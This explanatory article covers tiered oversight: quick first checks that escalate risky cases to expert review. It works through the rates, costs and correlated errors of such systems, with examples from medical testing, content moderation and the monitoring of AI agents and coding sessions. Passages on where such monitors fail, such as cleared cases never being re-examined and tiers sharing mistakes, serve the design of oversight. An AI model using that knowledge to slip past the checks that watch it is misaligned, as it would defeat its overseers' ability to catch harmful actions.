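# Tiered oversight of automated tools: from light screening to expert review

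## What is tiered oversight, and why use it?

Tiered oversight is a way of checking more items than anyone can examine closely. Every item gets a quick check, and only those that look risky or doubtful go on to a slower, more capable reviewer, such as a human specialist or a stronger AI model. Doctors and airport security staff worked this way long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Companies now use it to check social media posts, chatbot conversations, software changes, and the actions of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks on their own.

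OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a typical example, the procedure for handling threats of violence on the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. Suppose a user writes several messages about hurting a former boss. Automated systems analyze the messages. Some are classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat"; others compare content with lists of known harmful material. Only flagged conversations go to a trained reviewer, who reads the messages in context and considers any pattern in the user's behavior over time. The reviewer may decide that the user is writing a crime novel and dismiss the flag, or may find a real violation, in which case OpenAI bans the account. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, the company investigates further, a step it reserves for "a limited subset of cases." Mental health and behavioral experts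 help with difficult cases, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

### The basic terms

Each conversation in this example is a *case*, meaning one item to check. A case can also be a post, a bank transaction, a code change or an action by an AI agent. The automated scan is the *first check*, the light test that every case gets. Elsewhere, the first check may be a fixed rule, a small model or a quick look by a person. To *escalate* a case means to send it from one tier to the next. *Expert review* is the slower examination, by a specialist or a stronger model, that only some cases receive. A *cleared case* is one that the first check lets through without expert review. A *harmful case* is one that the system is meant to stop or correct.

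There can be more than two tiers. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends four for hospital paperwork: cheap models to sort the documents, mid-priced models to screen them broadly, the best models to judge selected ambiguous or risky ones, and people to handle those that are still unresolved or have very high stakes. The best models come before people because mid-priced models raise many false alarms, which would quickly overload human reviewers. A series like this, in which each check costs more than the last and handles only the cases the last one passed on, is called a *cascade*.

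Many first checks give each case a score, and the system escalates or blocks the case if the score reaches a set *threshold*. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes a guard that assigns a risk score from 0 to 100 to each action an AI agent proposes. Actions below the threshold run automatically, and the rest wait for a person. A lower threshold means fewer *misses*, which are harmful cases that the system lets through, but more *false alarms*, which are harmless cases that it flags. Where to set it depends on which mistake is worse. According to the medical review *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection*, doctors testing for a severe and highly contagious disease want to find nearly every patient, even if the test also flags some healthy people. They want more certainty when treatment can wait or has serious side effects.

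Six rates come up whenever people discuss such systems, and medical testing is a convenient place to learn them. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated the screening of 100,000 people for COVID-19. Everyone took a rapid test, and those who tested positive then took a slower and more accurate laboratory test. An infected person corresponds to a harmful case. The simulation covered a hospital, where 20,000 of the 100,000 people had the virus, and a border crossing, where only 50 did. These are the figures for the rapid test, the first check:

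| Term | Meaning | Hospital | Border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are harmful | 20% | 0.05% |
| Recall | Share of harmful cases that the check catches | 70% | 70% |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful cases that it lets through (one minus recall) | 30% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless cases that it flags | 3% | 3% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful | 85% | about 1% |
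| Escalation rate | Share of all cases that go to expert review | 16% | 3% |

The simulation used the same test in both places, so recall and the false-alarm rate do not change. Precision is much lower at the border because almost everyone there is healthy, so the 3% of healthy people who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the 70% of infected people who are correctly flagged. Medical writers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value." Recall and the miss rate can also describe a whole system with all its tiers, and those figures usually differ from the figures for the first check alone.

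### Who checks whom

In the ChatGPT example, an automated tool checks what people write, but the tool itself can also need checking. Canadian federal departments, for instance, have to give each project that automates administrative decisions an impact level from 1 to 4. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review for projects at level 2 or higher.

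AI systems increasingly review the work of other AI systems. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI uses one of its models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to review the sessions of its internal coding agents. The model looks for behavior that seems inconsistent with the user's intent or with internal rules, and sends suspicious sessions to people. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) proposes a similar system for healthcare, in which AI agents review the reasoning of other agents at their own tier or below and call in a clinician under conditions set in advance.

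*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people, possibly supported by technology, monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary. A cascade can fit this definition if it ends with a person. If it ends with a stronger model, it is still tiered oversight, but it counts as human oversight only if people supervise it in some other way.

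### Three common forms

Tiered systems differ mainly in how much the first check can settle on its own. In the simplest form, it can clear a case or escalate it, but it can't block anything. Turan's guard for AI agents works this way, as do the cascades that engineers build to detect rare objects or events. *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón, 2012) explains that each early stage of such a cascade has very high recall and a mediocre false-alarm rate, so it discards many of the obvious negatives and keeps nearly all the positives. Only the last stage can declare a positive. The design suits problems with few positives and many negatives, where removing the easy negatives saves most of the work.

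Other systems use two thresholds instead of one, clearing cases at one end of the scale, blocking those at the other end and escalating the middle. TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation* describes this for newly uploaded videos. If the automated system finds no violation, the video becomes available to viewers. If it detects a violation with high confidence, it removes the video automatically, mostly in clear-cut areas such as nudity. Anything in between goes to human moderators, with specialized teams for complex subjects such as misinformation.

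Trapeznikov and colleagues studied this form too, using the example of an explosives checkpoint that starts with a cheap infrared imager or metal detector, then uses a slower and more expensive scanner, and ends with inspection by a person. If the cheap sensor clearly identifies a bomb, the next stage is unnecessary and the delay could be deadly. They also worked out that the best rule for passing cases on combines two classifiers, one that leans toward "yes" and one that leans toward "no," and escalates the cases on which they disagree. Blocking at the first check saves experts from reviewing obvious violations as well as obviously harmless cases. It also means that a machine can act against someone before any person has reviewed the case. TikTok lets users appeal such removals.

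A third approach routes cases by kind rather than by score. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, sorts the actions of AI agents into three groups. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own. Medium-risk actions also run, but an operator is made aware of them. High-risk or irreversible actions need a person's explicit approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a personal example. Jarmak's agents may restart a service without asking, but they need fresh confirmation every time before deleting a branch of the code, no matter how many restarts have succeeded. The Canadian rules apply the same idea to whole projects. A project's impact level determines the safeguards it needs, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

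Fixed rules that send risky categories of action to a person are useful because a confident tool can still be wrong, and some mistakes are permanent. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, requests for a human often came even when the AI agents were highly confident, mainly because the system had rated the situation as high or critical risk. The drawback of fixed rules is that people also have to approve many harmless actions that fall into a risky category.

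In practice the forms mix. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. These criteria include both kinds of action, such as irreversible ones, and a confidence score. TikTok may also send a video to moderators simply because a great many people have watched it.

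### How it differs from layered defence and random sampling

In layered defence, which people sometimes confuse with tiered oversight, every case passes through every check and any one of them can stop it. This misses fewer cases than tiered oversight but produces more false alarms and requires more checks. In the hospital simulation, giving the laboratory test only to people with a positive rapid test found 12,600 of the 20,000 infected patients, with 48 false alarms. Giving everyone both tests, and treating either positive as an infection, would find 19,400 but produce 3,952 false alarms. It would also take 100,000 laboratory tests instead of 16,400. Pokharel and colleagues assumed here that the two tests make their mistakes independently, which may not be true of real tests. Layered defence is therefore attractive when misses do serious harm and every check is affordable. Tiered oversight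 is for when the better check is too expensive to use on everything.

Pure random sampling also saves expert time, but reviewers pick cases by chance, without a first check. When harmful cases are rare, this finds very few of them. At the simulated border crossing, the rapid test sends about 3,030 people to the laboratory, and about 35 of them have the virus. A random group of the same size would include one or two people with the virus.

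Random sampling is good for measuring how common harm is, because chance picks the cases and the result doesn't depend on the first check's judgment. Many tiered systems therefore include a *random audit*, in which experts review a random sample of cleared cases to estimate what the first check misses. Jarmak recommends sampling the cases that automated monitors did not flag. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a system for appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment. The system puts its clear decisions in a queue, and reviewers sample 10% of them.

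### Why use it, and what it costs

Expert attention is scarce. Even TikTok, which has more than 40,000 people working on safety, has an automated system review every upload first. AI agents make the shortage worse because they work continuously and in large numbers. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that one supervisor cannot review every decision made by a fleet of agents, so oversight becomes a matter of choosing which agents to scrutinize. AWS points out that uniform oversight either greatly slows routine work or misses high-consequence decisions. Sending everything to a person also saves no work, which is why *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* counts it as a good sign that 5 of its 11 test cases could proceed without mandatory review.

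The other reason is that harmful cases are usually rare. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* notes that in medicine, too, most conditions doctors screen for are rare in the general population. An expert who reviewed every case would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. But rarity also makes the first check's flags unreliable. Jarmak notes that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. A light check can therefore be accurate enough to clear most cases but not to settle the ones it flags.

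The drawback is that a cleared case normally gets no second look. On its page about combating child sexual exploitation, OpenAI states that internal human expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse." At the simulated border, the rapid test clears 15 of the 50 infected travelers. The laboratory test might well have caught them, but the laboratory never receives their samples, so improving the expert tier would not help detect them.

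Random audits and complaints from the public reopen a few cleared cases. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, lists user reports alongside classifiers as a way for published posts to reach moderators. Appeals help less because they mostly correct wrongful removals, and someone whose harmful video stays up has no reason to appeal.

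## How much can two tiers catch, and what do they cost?

A few rates are enough to estimate how many harmful cases a two-tier system will catch, how many false alarms it will raise and what it will cost. The calculations here are for the simplest system, in which only the expert can block a case.

### From the first check to the expert

Write π for the base rate, R for the first check's recall and F for its false-alarm rate. Two groups of cases reach the expert. Harmful cases are a share π of the total, and the first check flags a share R of them, so they contribute πR. Harmless cases are the remaining 1 − π, and the first check wrongly flags a share F of those, so they contribute (1 − π)F. The escalation rate, p, is the sum:

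p = πR + (1 − π)F

Suppose a company has 100,000 cases to check and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. The first check has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 95 harmful cases and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so 5,090 cases, or about 5.1% of the total, go to the expert. Only 95 of those 5,090 are harmful, so the first check's precision is 1.9%.

Suppose the expert catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The expert then catches about 86 of the 95 harmful cases that arrive and wrongly flags about 50 of the 4,995 harmless ones. About 63% of the cases the whole system flags are therefore harmful.

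The general formulas follow from the fact that both tiers have to flag a case before the system blocks it. Write R₂ and F₂ for the expert's recall and false-alarm rate. If the two tiers make their mistakes independently, the rates multiply:

System recall = R × R₂

System false-alarm rate = F × F₂

System precision = πRR₂ ÷ [πRR₂ + (1 − π)FF₂]

Medical researchers use equivalent formulas for tests given one after the other, as in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on neglected tropical diseases.

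If the first check costs c₁ per case and the expert costs c₂, the average cost per case is:

Cost per case = c₁ + p × c₂

At 1 cent per first check and $10 per expert review, the company pays $1,000 for the first checks and $50,900 for the reviews. The total is $51,900, or about 52 cents per case. Here is how that compares with using either tier alone:

| | First check alone | Expert reviews everything | Two tiers |
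|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases caught, of 100 | 95 | 90 | about 86 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 999 | about 50 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 8.3% | 63% |
| Cost | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $51,900 |

The two-tier system catches fewer harmful cases than either tier would alone, because either tier can miss a case, but it also raises far fewer false alarms. Sending everything to the expert would catch four or five more harmful cases for an extra $948,100. That is about $210,000 per additional catch, which might be reasonable for finding a bomb but not a spam comment.

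### Why the first check sets a ceiling

System recall cannot be higher than the first check's recall. In the example, a perfect expert would catch 95 harmful cases, and the other five would get through. If the first check's recall were 60%, a perfect expert would catch 60.

For the simulated border crossing in the previous section, Pokharel and colleagues calculated that the laboratory test alone would find 45 of the 50 infected travelers, with 1,999 false alarms. Giving it only to people with a positive rapid test would find 32, with 60 false alarms. They point out that swapping the order of the tests would not change these numbers, since a person has to test positive on both either way. The order does affect cost and speed. With the rapid test first, the average wait for a result is about an hour and a quarter, compared with 24 hours for the laboratory test alone.

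The expert's mistakes can matter more than the ceiling set by the first check. In the 100,000-case example, the first check misses 5 harmful cases and the expert misses 9 or 10 of the rest, so training the expert would help more than improving the first check. But a weak expert is easier to spot than a weak first check, because someone else can review the same cases.

### Why false alarms usually set the cost

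Of the $50,900 that the company spends on expert review, $49,950 goes to reviewing harmless cases. Halving the first check's false-alarm rate would cut the bill by almost $25,000, while halving the share of harmful cases would cut it by about $450. As a rule of thumb, most of the expert's cases are false alarms whenever the first check's false-alarm rate is higher than the base rate, as it nearly always is when harm is rare.

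As at the border crossing, precision falls when harmful cases are rarer. If only 10 of the 100,000 cases were harmful, the company would still pay about $51,100, but precision would drop from 63% to 15%.

Two tiers save money only if the expert reviews they avoid would have cost more than the first checks. By the cost formula, this means the escalation rate p must be less than 1 − c₁/c₂. When the first check costs a thousandth as much as the expert, as in the example, two tiers save money at almost any escalation rate. When the two costs are closer, the rate has to be much lower.

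*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (Hossen, Mistry and Kamal, 2026) describes an inspection system for small garment factories that runs on a computer costing around $100. The first check is a small neural network that has learned to reproduce pictures of normal fabric. If it reproduces a picture badly, the fabric may have a defect such as a hole or an oil spot, so the picture goes to a larger network that locates and classifies defects. In a test on 249 pictures, 20 of which showed defects, the first check flagged all 20 but also flagged 113 of the 229 pictures of clean fabric. More than half of all pictures therefore went to the larger network, and 85% of those were false alarms.

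Hossen and colleagues calculated that if 1% of pictures showed defects instead of 8%, the escalation rate would fall only from 53% to 50%. Reducing it substantially would require a lower false-alarm rate.

They measured a 5.1% saving in computing time, and even that overstates the benefit. The first check took 22.7 milliseconds per picture and the larger network took 42.5, so by the formula above the system had to escalate fewer than 47% of pictures to save any time, but it escalated 53%. The small saving appeared because the larger network ran more slowly, at 47.8 milliseconds, when they timed it alone. The complete system processed pictures 1.36 times as fast as the larger network alone, but 91% of that gain came from loading pictures while the networks were working, which a one-tier system could also do.

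Hossen and colleagues project that a false-alarm rate of 20% would reduce computing time by 29%, and a rate of 1% would reduce it by 45%. Both projections assume that the first check would still catch every defect, which they did not test. The first check caught all 20 defects in their study, but this result is less reliable because they chose the threshold using the same 249 pictures. With so few defects, the true recall could be as low as 83%.

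### What it costs to escalate less

How much recall a company loses by raising the threshold depends on how reliably the first check scores harmful cases higher than harmless ones.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *WebOverlay*, measured this trade-off at Google. They wanted to find web pages on which a cookie banner or pop-up covers the content, since these cause trouble for software that collects and indexes pages. They had a good vision model for the job and tried putting an older, cheaper detector in front of it. On 2,364 pages, 420 of which had such an overlay, they varied the detector's threshold and counted how many overlays got past it to the better model:

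| Share of pages sent to the better model | Share of overlays that reached it |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | 100.0% |
| 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 74.7% | 86.4% |
| 62.6% | 79.0% |
| 46.7% | 69.0% |
| 36.4% | 60.2% |

The detector cut the better model's work roughly in half but permanently lost almost a third of the overlays. Picking 46.7% of the pages at random would have kept about 46.7% of the overlays, so the detector did better than chance, but not by much. Another cheap model was useless as a first check because it gave nearly every page the same score.

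Huang and colleagues concluded that a cascade is worthwhile only when the first check costs almost nothing and ranks cases well. Where a missed overlay would silently corrupt the data, they recommend running the better model on every page and using the cascade only during traffic peaks. A cascade was unattractive for their problem partly because overlays were common, so even a perfect first check would have had to escalate 18% of pages. The better model also costs only $63 per million pages, which leaves little to save. A company that pays a human expert $10 per case might accept a first check that this team rejected.

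### How two checks combine to give a reliable answer

The *likelihood ratio* helps explain how a first check with 1.9% precision can be part of a system with 63% precision. This ratio is a check's recall divided by its false-alarm rate, and it measures how many times more likely the check is to flag a harmful case than a harmless one. In the example, the ratio is 95% ÷ 5%, or 19, for the first check and 90% ÷ 1%, or 90, for the expert.

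Each check that flags a case multiplies the odds that the case is harmful by that check's likelihood ratio. Before any check, the odds are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. After the first check flags the case, they are 19 to 999, or about 1 to 53. After the expert flags it too, they are 1,710 to 999, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a 63% chance. A flag from the expert alone would raise the odds to only 90 to 999, which is why having the expert review everything has a precision of just 8.3%.

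*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to security testing, in which testers attack an AI model many times and use software to judge which attacks worked. A simple tool that looks for telltale phrases, such as an opening that sounds like agreement, flags 90% of successful attacks but also 30% of failed ones, often because the model quoted a harmful phrase while refusing. If 5% of attacks succeed, only 14% of the tool's reports are correct. If a second AI model with a recall of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10% then checks those reports, precision rises to 57%, but recall falls from 90% to about 77% because the second model rejects some genuine successes. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the two tools make mistakes independently.

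### When both tiers make the same mistakes

That assumption is often wrong. A chatbot conversation that a classifier mistakes for a threat probably contains violent language, so a human reviewer is also more likely to misjudge it than a conversation about gardening. An expert who wrongly flags 1% of all harmless cases may wrongly flag 5% or 10% of the harmless cases that the first check passes to them.

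Statisticians handle this by adding a correction to each product. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the formulas:

System recall = R × R₂ + covariance among harmful cases

System false-alarm rate = F × F₂ + covariance among harmless cases

The covariance measures how much more often the two tiers flag the same case than they would by chance. For harmless cases, it equals the correlation between the tiers multiplied by the square root of F(1 − F)F₂(1 − F₂). For harmful cases, R and R₂ replace F and F₂. A correlation of 0 means the tiers err independently.

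Applied to the 100,000 cases, with the same correlation for harmful and harmless ones, the correction has a large effect:

| Correlation between tiers | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 86 | 267 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 87 | 483 | 15% |
| As high as these rates allow | 90 | 999 | 8% |

In the last row, the first check flags every case that the expert would flag. The expert then raises as many false alarms as they would by reviewing everything, so the first check saves money but doesn't improve precision. A correlation of only 0.2 produces almost ten times as many false alarms as independence does.

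Shared mistakes slightly increase the number of harmful cases caught, because the first check has already lost some of the cases that the expert would have missed. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in medicine. Recall still can't exceed that of the first check. Independence helps the expert throw out false alarms, but it doesn't recover harmful cases that the first check has cleared.

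Medical data show how far real tests can be from independent. Fanshawe and colleagues studied patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, and 63 of those tested positive again. If the results had been independent, only about 11 would have. The correlation between the two results was 0.48. A strong correlation is expected when the same test is repeated, because some people without cancer presumably bleed for another reason and the second test finds the blood again.

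### How often language models share errors

Many cascades now use one language model to check cases and a stronger one to review them. Noumi and colleagues warn that if both are the same model with different instructions, the second adds little. They advise using a different company's model, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule. Researchers have tested the first option most thoroughly, and the results are discouraging.

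*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, with more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a second-tier model with a more accurate one could therefore make that tier's mistakes more like those of other accurate models.

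These percentages can't go straight into the formulas above, because they count only questions that both models got wrong. A yes-or-no check has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. How well a cascade works depends on how often the second model is wrong on the same cases as the first.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. Kohli estimated that the nine together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent models. The models got about a third of the items wrong, and people disagree on many of them,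 so the correlation may differ for a check that is usually right. It also varied widely between pairs of models, from 0.16 to 0.60, which is a good reason for a company to measure the overlap between its own two tiers instead of assuming it from the brand names.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, for 98.4% of questions about Colombian law, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. But the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer, and a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

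The most direct evidence about cascades comes from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who studied automated grading of texts such as student essays and chatbot replies in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. In their simulated cascades, a cheap model called Jev graded everything first. Its confident grades stood, and its uncertain ones went to a language model. To see whether the second tier could have corrected Jev's worst mistakes, they took 84 grades on which Jev was confident and wrong, and compared them with the grades three language models gave. The language models repeated Jev's mistake 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. This is more overlap than one might expect, since Jev returns only probabilities, with no written reasoning. For a second cheap model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

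As a result, the cascades saved money but hardly improved accuracy. With Jev first, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half the cost on seven of the nine sets of texts. But even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade that used the vendors' cheaper language models beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 percentage points. Some of Jev's "mistakes" may be matters of taste, because human graders had disagreed with each other about most of the confident errors that several people had graded. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same overlap when they used the vendors' more expensive models.

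A second tier can improve accuracy even when it shares errors with the first. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had one model judge 300 factual claims and then let a more elaborate procedure overrule it. In this procedure, two AI roles propose quotations as evidence and an auditor model judges what each quotation proves. This raised accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model, but also overturned 4 or 5 of every 100 correct verdicts. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the procedure more independent of the first model.

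Pavlíček and colleagues deliberately gave every model the same evidence, and the models in the other language-model studies also judged the same material. In many real cascades, the expert has more information. The laboratory at the border runs a different kind of test, and OpenAI's reviewers can look at a user's behavior over time. With this extra information, an expert can correct a mistake that any reader of the original text would make.

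## Which cases should be sent to the expert?

A review is worth paying for when the harm it is likely to prevent would cost more than the review itself. Write q for the chance that a particular case is harmful, L for the loss if a harmful case gets through, c for the cost of a review and r for the expert's chance of catching the harm. Without a review, the expected loss is q × L. The expert prevents a share r of that loss, so a review saves q × r × L on average. Escalating pays when this saving is larger than c:

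Escalate when q > c ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a review costs $10 and the expert catches 90% of harmful cases. If a miss would cost the company $5,000, a review is worth paying for when the chance of harm is above 10 ÷ 4,500, or about 0.2%. If a miss would cost $100, that threshold rises to 10 ÷ 90, or about 11%. A payment with a 2% chance of being fraudulent should therefore go to the expert if $5,000 is at stake, but not if only $100 is. The same reasoning works for any first check that estimates risk, including tools that score code changes.

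In the example of 100,000 cases, 1.9% of the flagged cases were harmful. Reviewing the flagged cases saves money on average if missing a harmful case costs more than about $600. Reviewing the cleared cases too saves money only if a miss costs more than $210,000, the cost of catching each additional harmful case.

The formula requires a probability of harm, and many first checks don't produce one. A risk score of 20 out of 100 may not mean a 20% chance of harm. A company can test this by comparing past scores with outcomes. If the first check gave each case in a group a 2% chance of harm, about 2% of them should have been harmful. Engineers call a check that passes this test *well calibrated*. The formula also leaves out the expert's false alarms. If those are expensive, the company should add their expected cost to c.

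### Escalating when the first check is unsure

Many systems escalate the cases on which the first check has low confidence, without estimating losses. A fact-checking service, for example, might automate its confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. Researchers call this a *reject option*, because the classifier can decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, and the standard version is now known as Chow's rule.

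Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of c. If the classifier's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving that answer incurs an average penalty of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore answer when 1 − p is less than c, and reject the case otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no classifier with a rejection penalty of 0.2. It answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. To follow this rule, a classifier only has to determine which side of each threshold the probability falls on, since the answer is "yes" at both 88% and 96%.

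This has the same structure as the two-threshold systems that clear some cases, block others and escalate the middle. But Chow's rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and assumes that whoever receives the escalated cases is always right. Changing these assumptions can move the thresholds substantially. Suppose a miss costs $5,000, wrongly blocking a harmless case costs $50 and a review costs $10. With a perfect expert, the company should escalate every case with a chance of harm between 0.2% and 80%, and block anything above that. If the expert misses 10% of harmful cases, the upper threshold falls to about 7%, because above that level blocking every case costs less than reviewing them and missing some of the harm. Automatic blocking can therefore make sense even when a case is far from certain to be harmful, provided that wrongful blocks cost little, for instance because users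 can easily reverse them.

Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. In content moderation, that could mean one threshold for threats and another for spam.

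A classifier can also be wrong without being unsure. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish between rejecting a case because it is ambiguous and rejecting it because it is new. A joke between friends that reads like a threat is ambiguous, while a threat in slang that does not appear in the training data is new. Low confidence is a reasonable sign of ambiguity, but a classifier can give a confident answer about something unlike all its training data. Catching new kinds of cases therefore requires a separate test of how closely each case resembles the training data.

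### When low confidence is a poor guide

Low confidence suggests that the first check may be wrong, but not that the expert would do better. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) worked out that a cascade of two models should ideally escalate a case when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty set for using the second model.

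Suppose the first model has a 55% chance of being right on one case and the second has a 58% chance, while on another case their chances are 70% and 95%. A system that escalates the cases where the first model is least confident would send the 55% case first, even though the second model would raise the chance of a right answer by only 3 percentage points there, compared with 25 on the other case.

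Confidence alone works perfectly if ranking cases by the first model's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. This happens, for example, when the second model is equally likely to be right on every case, because then only the first model's accuracy varies. Chow's always-correct expert is an extreme case of this. A strong general-purpose model may come close enough, which would explain why confidence-based cascades often do well in practice.

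Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three situations in which confidence fails as a guide to which cases to send on, and tested each on image recognition. One arises when the second tier is a specialist. They paired a small general model with a larger one trained mainly on pictures of dogs. A cascade based on confidence sent the specialist pictures of other things, on which it could be worse than the general model. When they trained the second model on all the pictures, confidence worked about as well as a rule that considered both models. The same problem can occur when the second tier is human. A moderator who specializes in medical misinformation may be no better than the classifier at recognizing a financial scam.

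Escalation is also wasted when noisy labels leave the second model as unsure as the first. The researchers gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of 100 categories, so neither model could learn to recognize those categories. The first model had low confidence on pictures from them, so the cascade kept escalating these pictures to a second model that could also only guess. Escalating posts on which human reviewers disagree could be similarly wasteful, because another opinion may not settle them.

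Confidence can also mislead when new data differ from the training data. In this test, the training set had 500 pictures in each common category and 50 in each rare one, but the test set had the same number in every category. The larger model did better on the rare categories, and the first model's confidence was a poor guide to where the larger model would do better.

As a remedy, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a very small neural network to predict when the second model would be right and the first wrong. It used only the first model's output, so the cascade didn't have to run the second model to decide whether to run it. The small network improved accuracy in all three situations, but it did little when the second model was a good generalist. In one version of the dog experiment, it also learned quirks of its training examples and did badly on new ones. The researchers tested only image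 models, so the size of the benefit for text or human experts is unknown.

### Learning where the expert does better

When the expert is a person, researchers call this approach *learning to defer*. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits the idea to David Madras and colleagues. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag developed an influential method that trains a classifier and a deferral rule together, using examples of the expert's past decisions. During training, "ask the expert" is one more possible answer, and it counts as a mistake if the expert got that case wrong.

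A small change to a model usually leaves its number of mistakes the same, so counting mistakes rarely shows how to adjust the model. Mozannar and Sontag therefore devised a smoother measure of error to minimize instead. They proved that it is *consistent*, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing it leads to the best possible combination of classifier and deferral rule.

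Training the two parts together lets the classifier concentrate on the cases that won't go to the expert. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, demonstrated this with a small simulation in which a model and a human estimated numbers. A model trained to handle every case had an average error of 0.0053 on its own, and 0.0020 when the best deferral rule sent some cases to the human. When the model was trained on the assumption that the human would take the hard cases, the error fell to 0.0009.

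But when they combined the specialized model with the deferral rule designed for the other model, the error rose to 0.0031, because the specialized model was now receiving cases it had never learned to handle. This could happen in a real company whenever experts are ill or overloaded. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue against joint training for this reason, since the classifier is worst on the cases most likely to be deferred.

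Okati and colleagues also tested their method on 24,783 tweets that human raters had labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Their method achieved the lowest error rate of any they tried when it could send up to 80% of the tweets to people. That requires a lot of human work. The test also favored humans because it treated the label most raters chose as correct, and those raters included the people being evaluated.

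All these methods require information about how well the expert does on different kinds of cases. A working cascade collects this information only for the cases it escalates, which are not typical. The company may not know how well its experts would do on cases that the first check clears. Random audits can provide this information and also measure what the first check misses.

### When there are only so many reviews

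So far, the company has been able to buy as many reviews as it wants at $10 each. In practice, the number of trained reviewers is often fixed, at least for the day. Suppose the first check has sorted 100,000 cases into four groups by their chance of harm. A miss costs $5,000 and the expert catches 90% of harmful cases:

| Chance of harm | Cases | Harmful cases | Average saving per review, after its cost |
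|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | $440 |
| 2% | 1,600 | 32 | $80 |
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 20 | $12.50 |
| About 0.01% | 94,000 | 8 | A loss of almost $10 |

With no limit on reviews, the company should review the top three groups, which takes 6,000 reviews and catches about 83 of the 100 harmful cases. If it can manage only 2,000 reviews, it should review the top two groups, which catches about 65. One more review would then save another $12.50, an amount economists call the *shadow price* of a review. Adding it to c raises the review threshold from 0.2% to 0.5% (22.50 ÷ 4,500). If there is room for only 400 reviews, the shadow price rises to $80 and the threshold to 2%.

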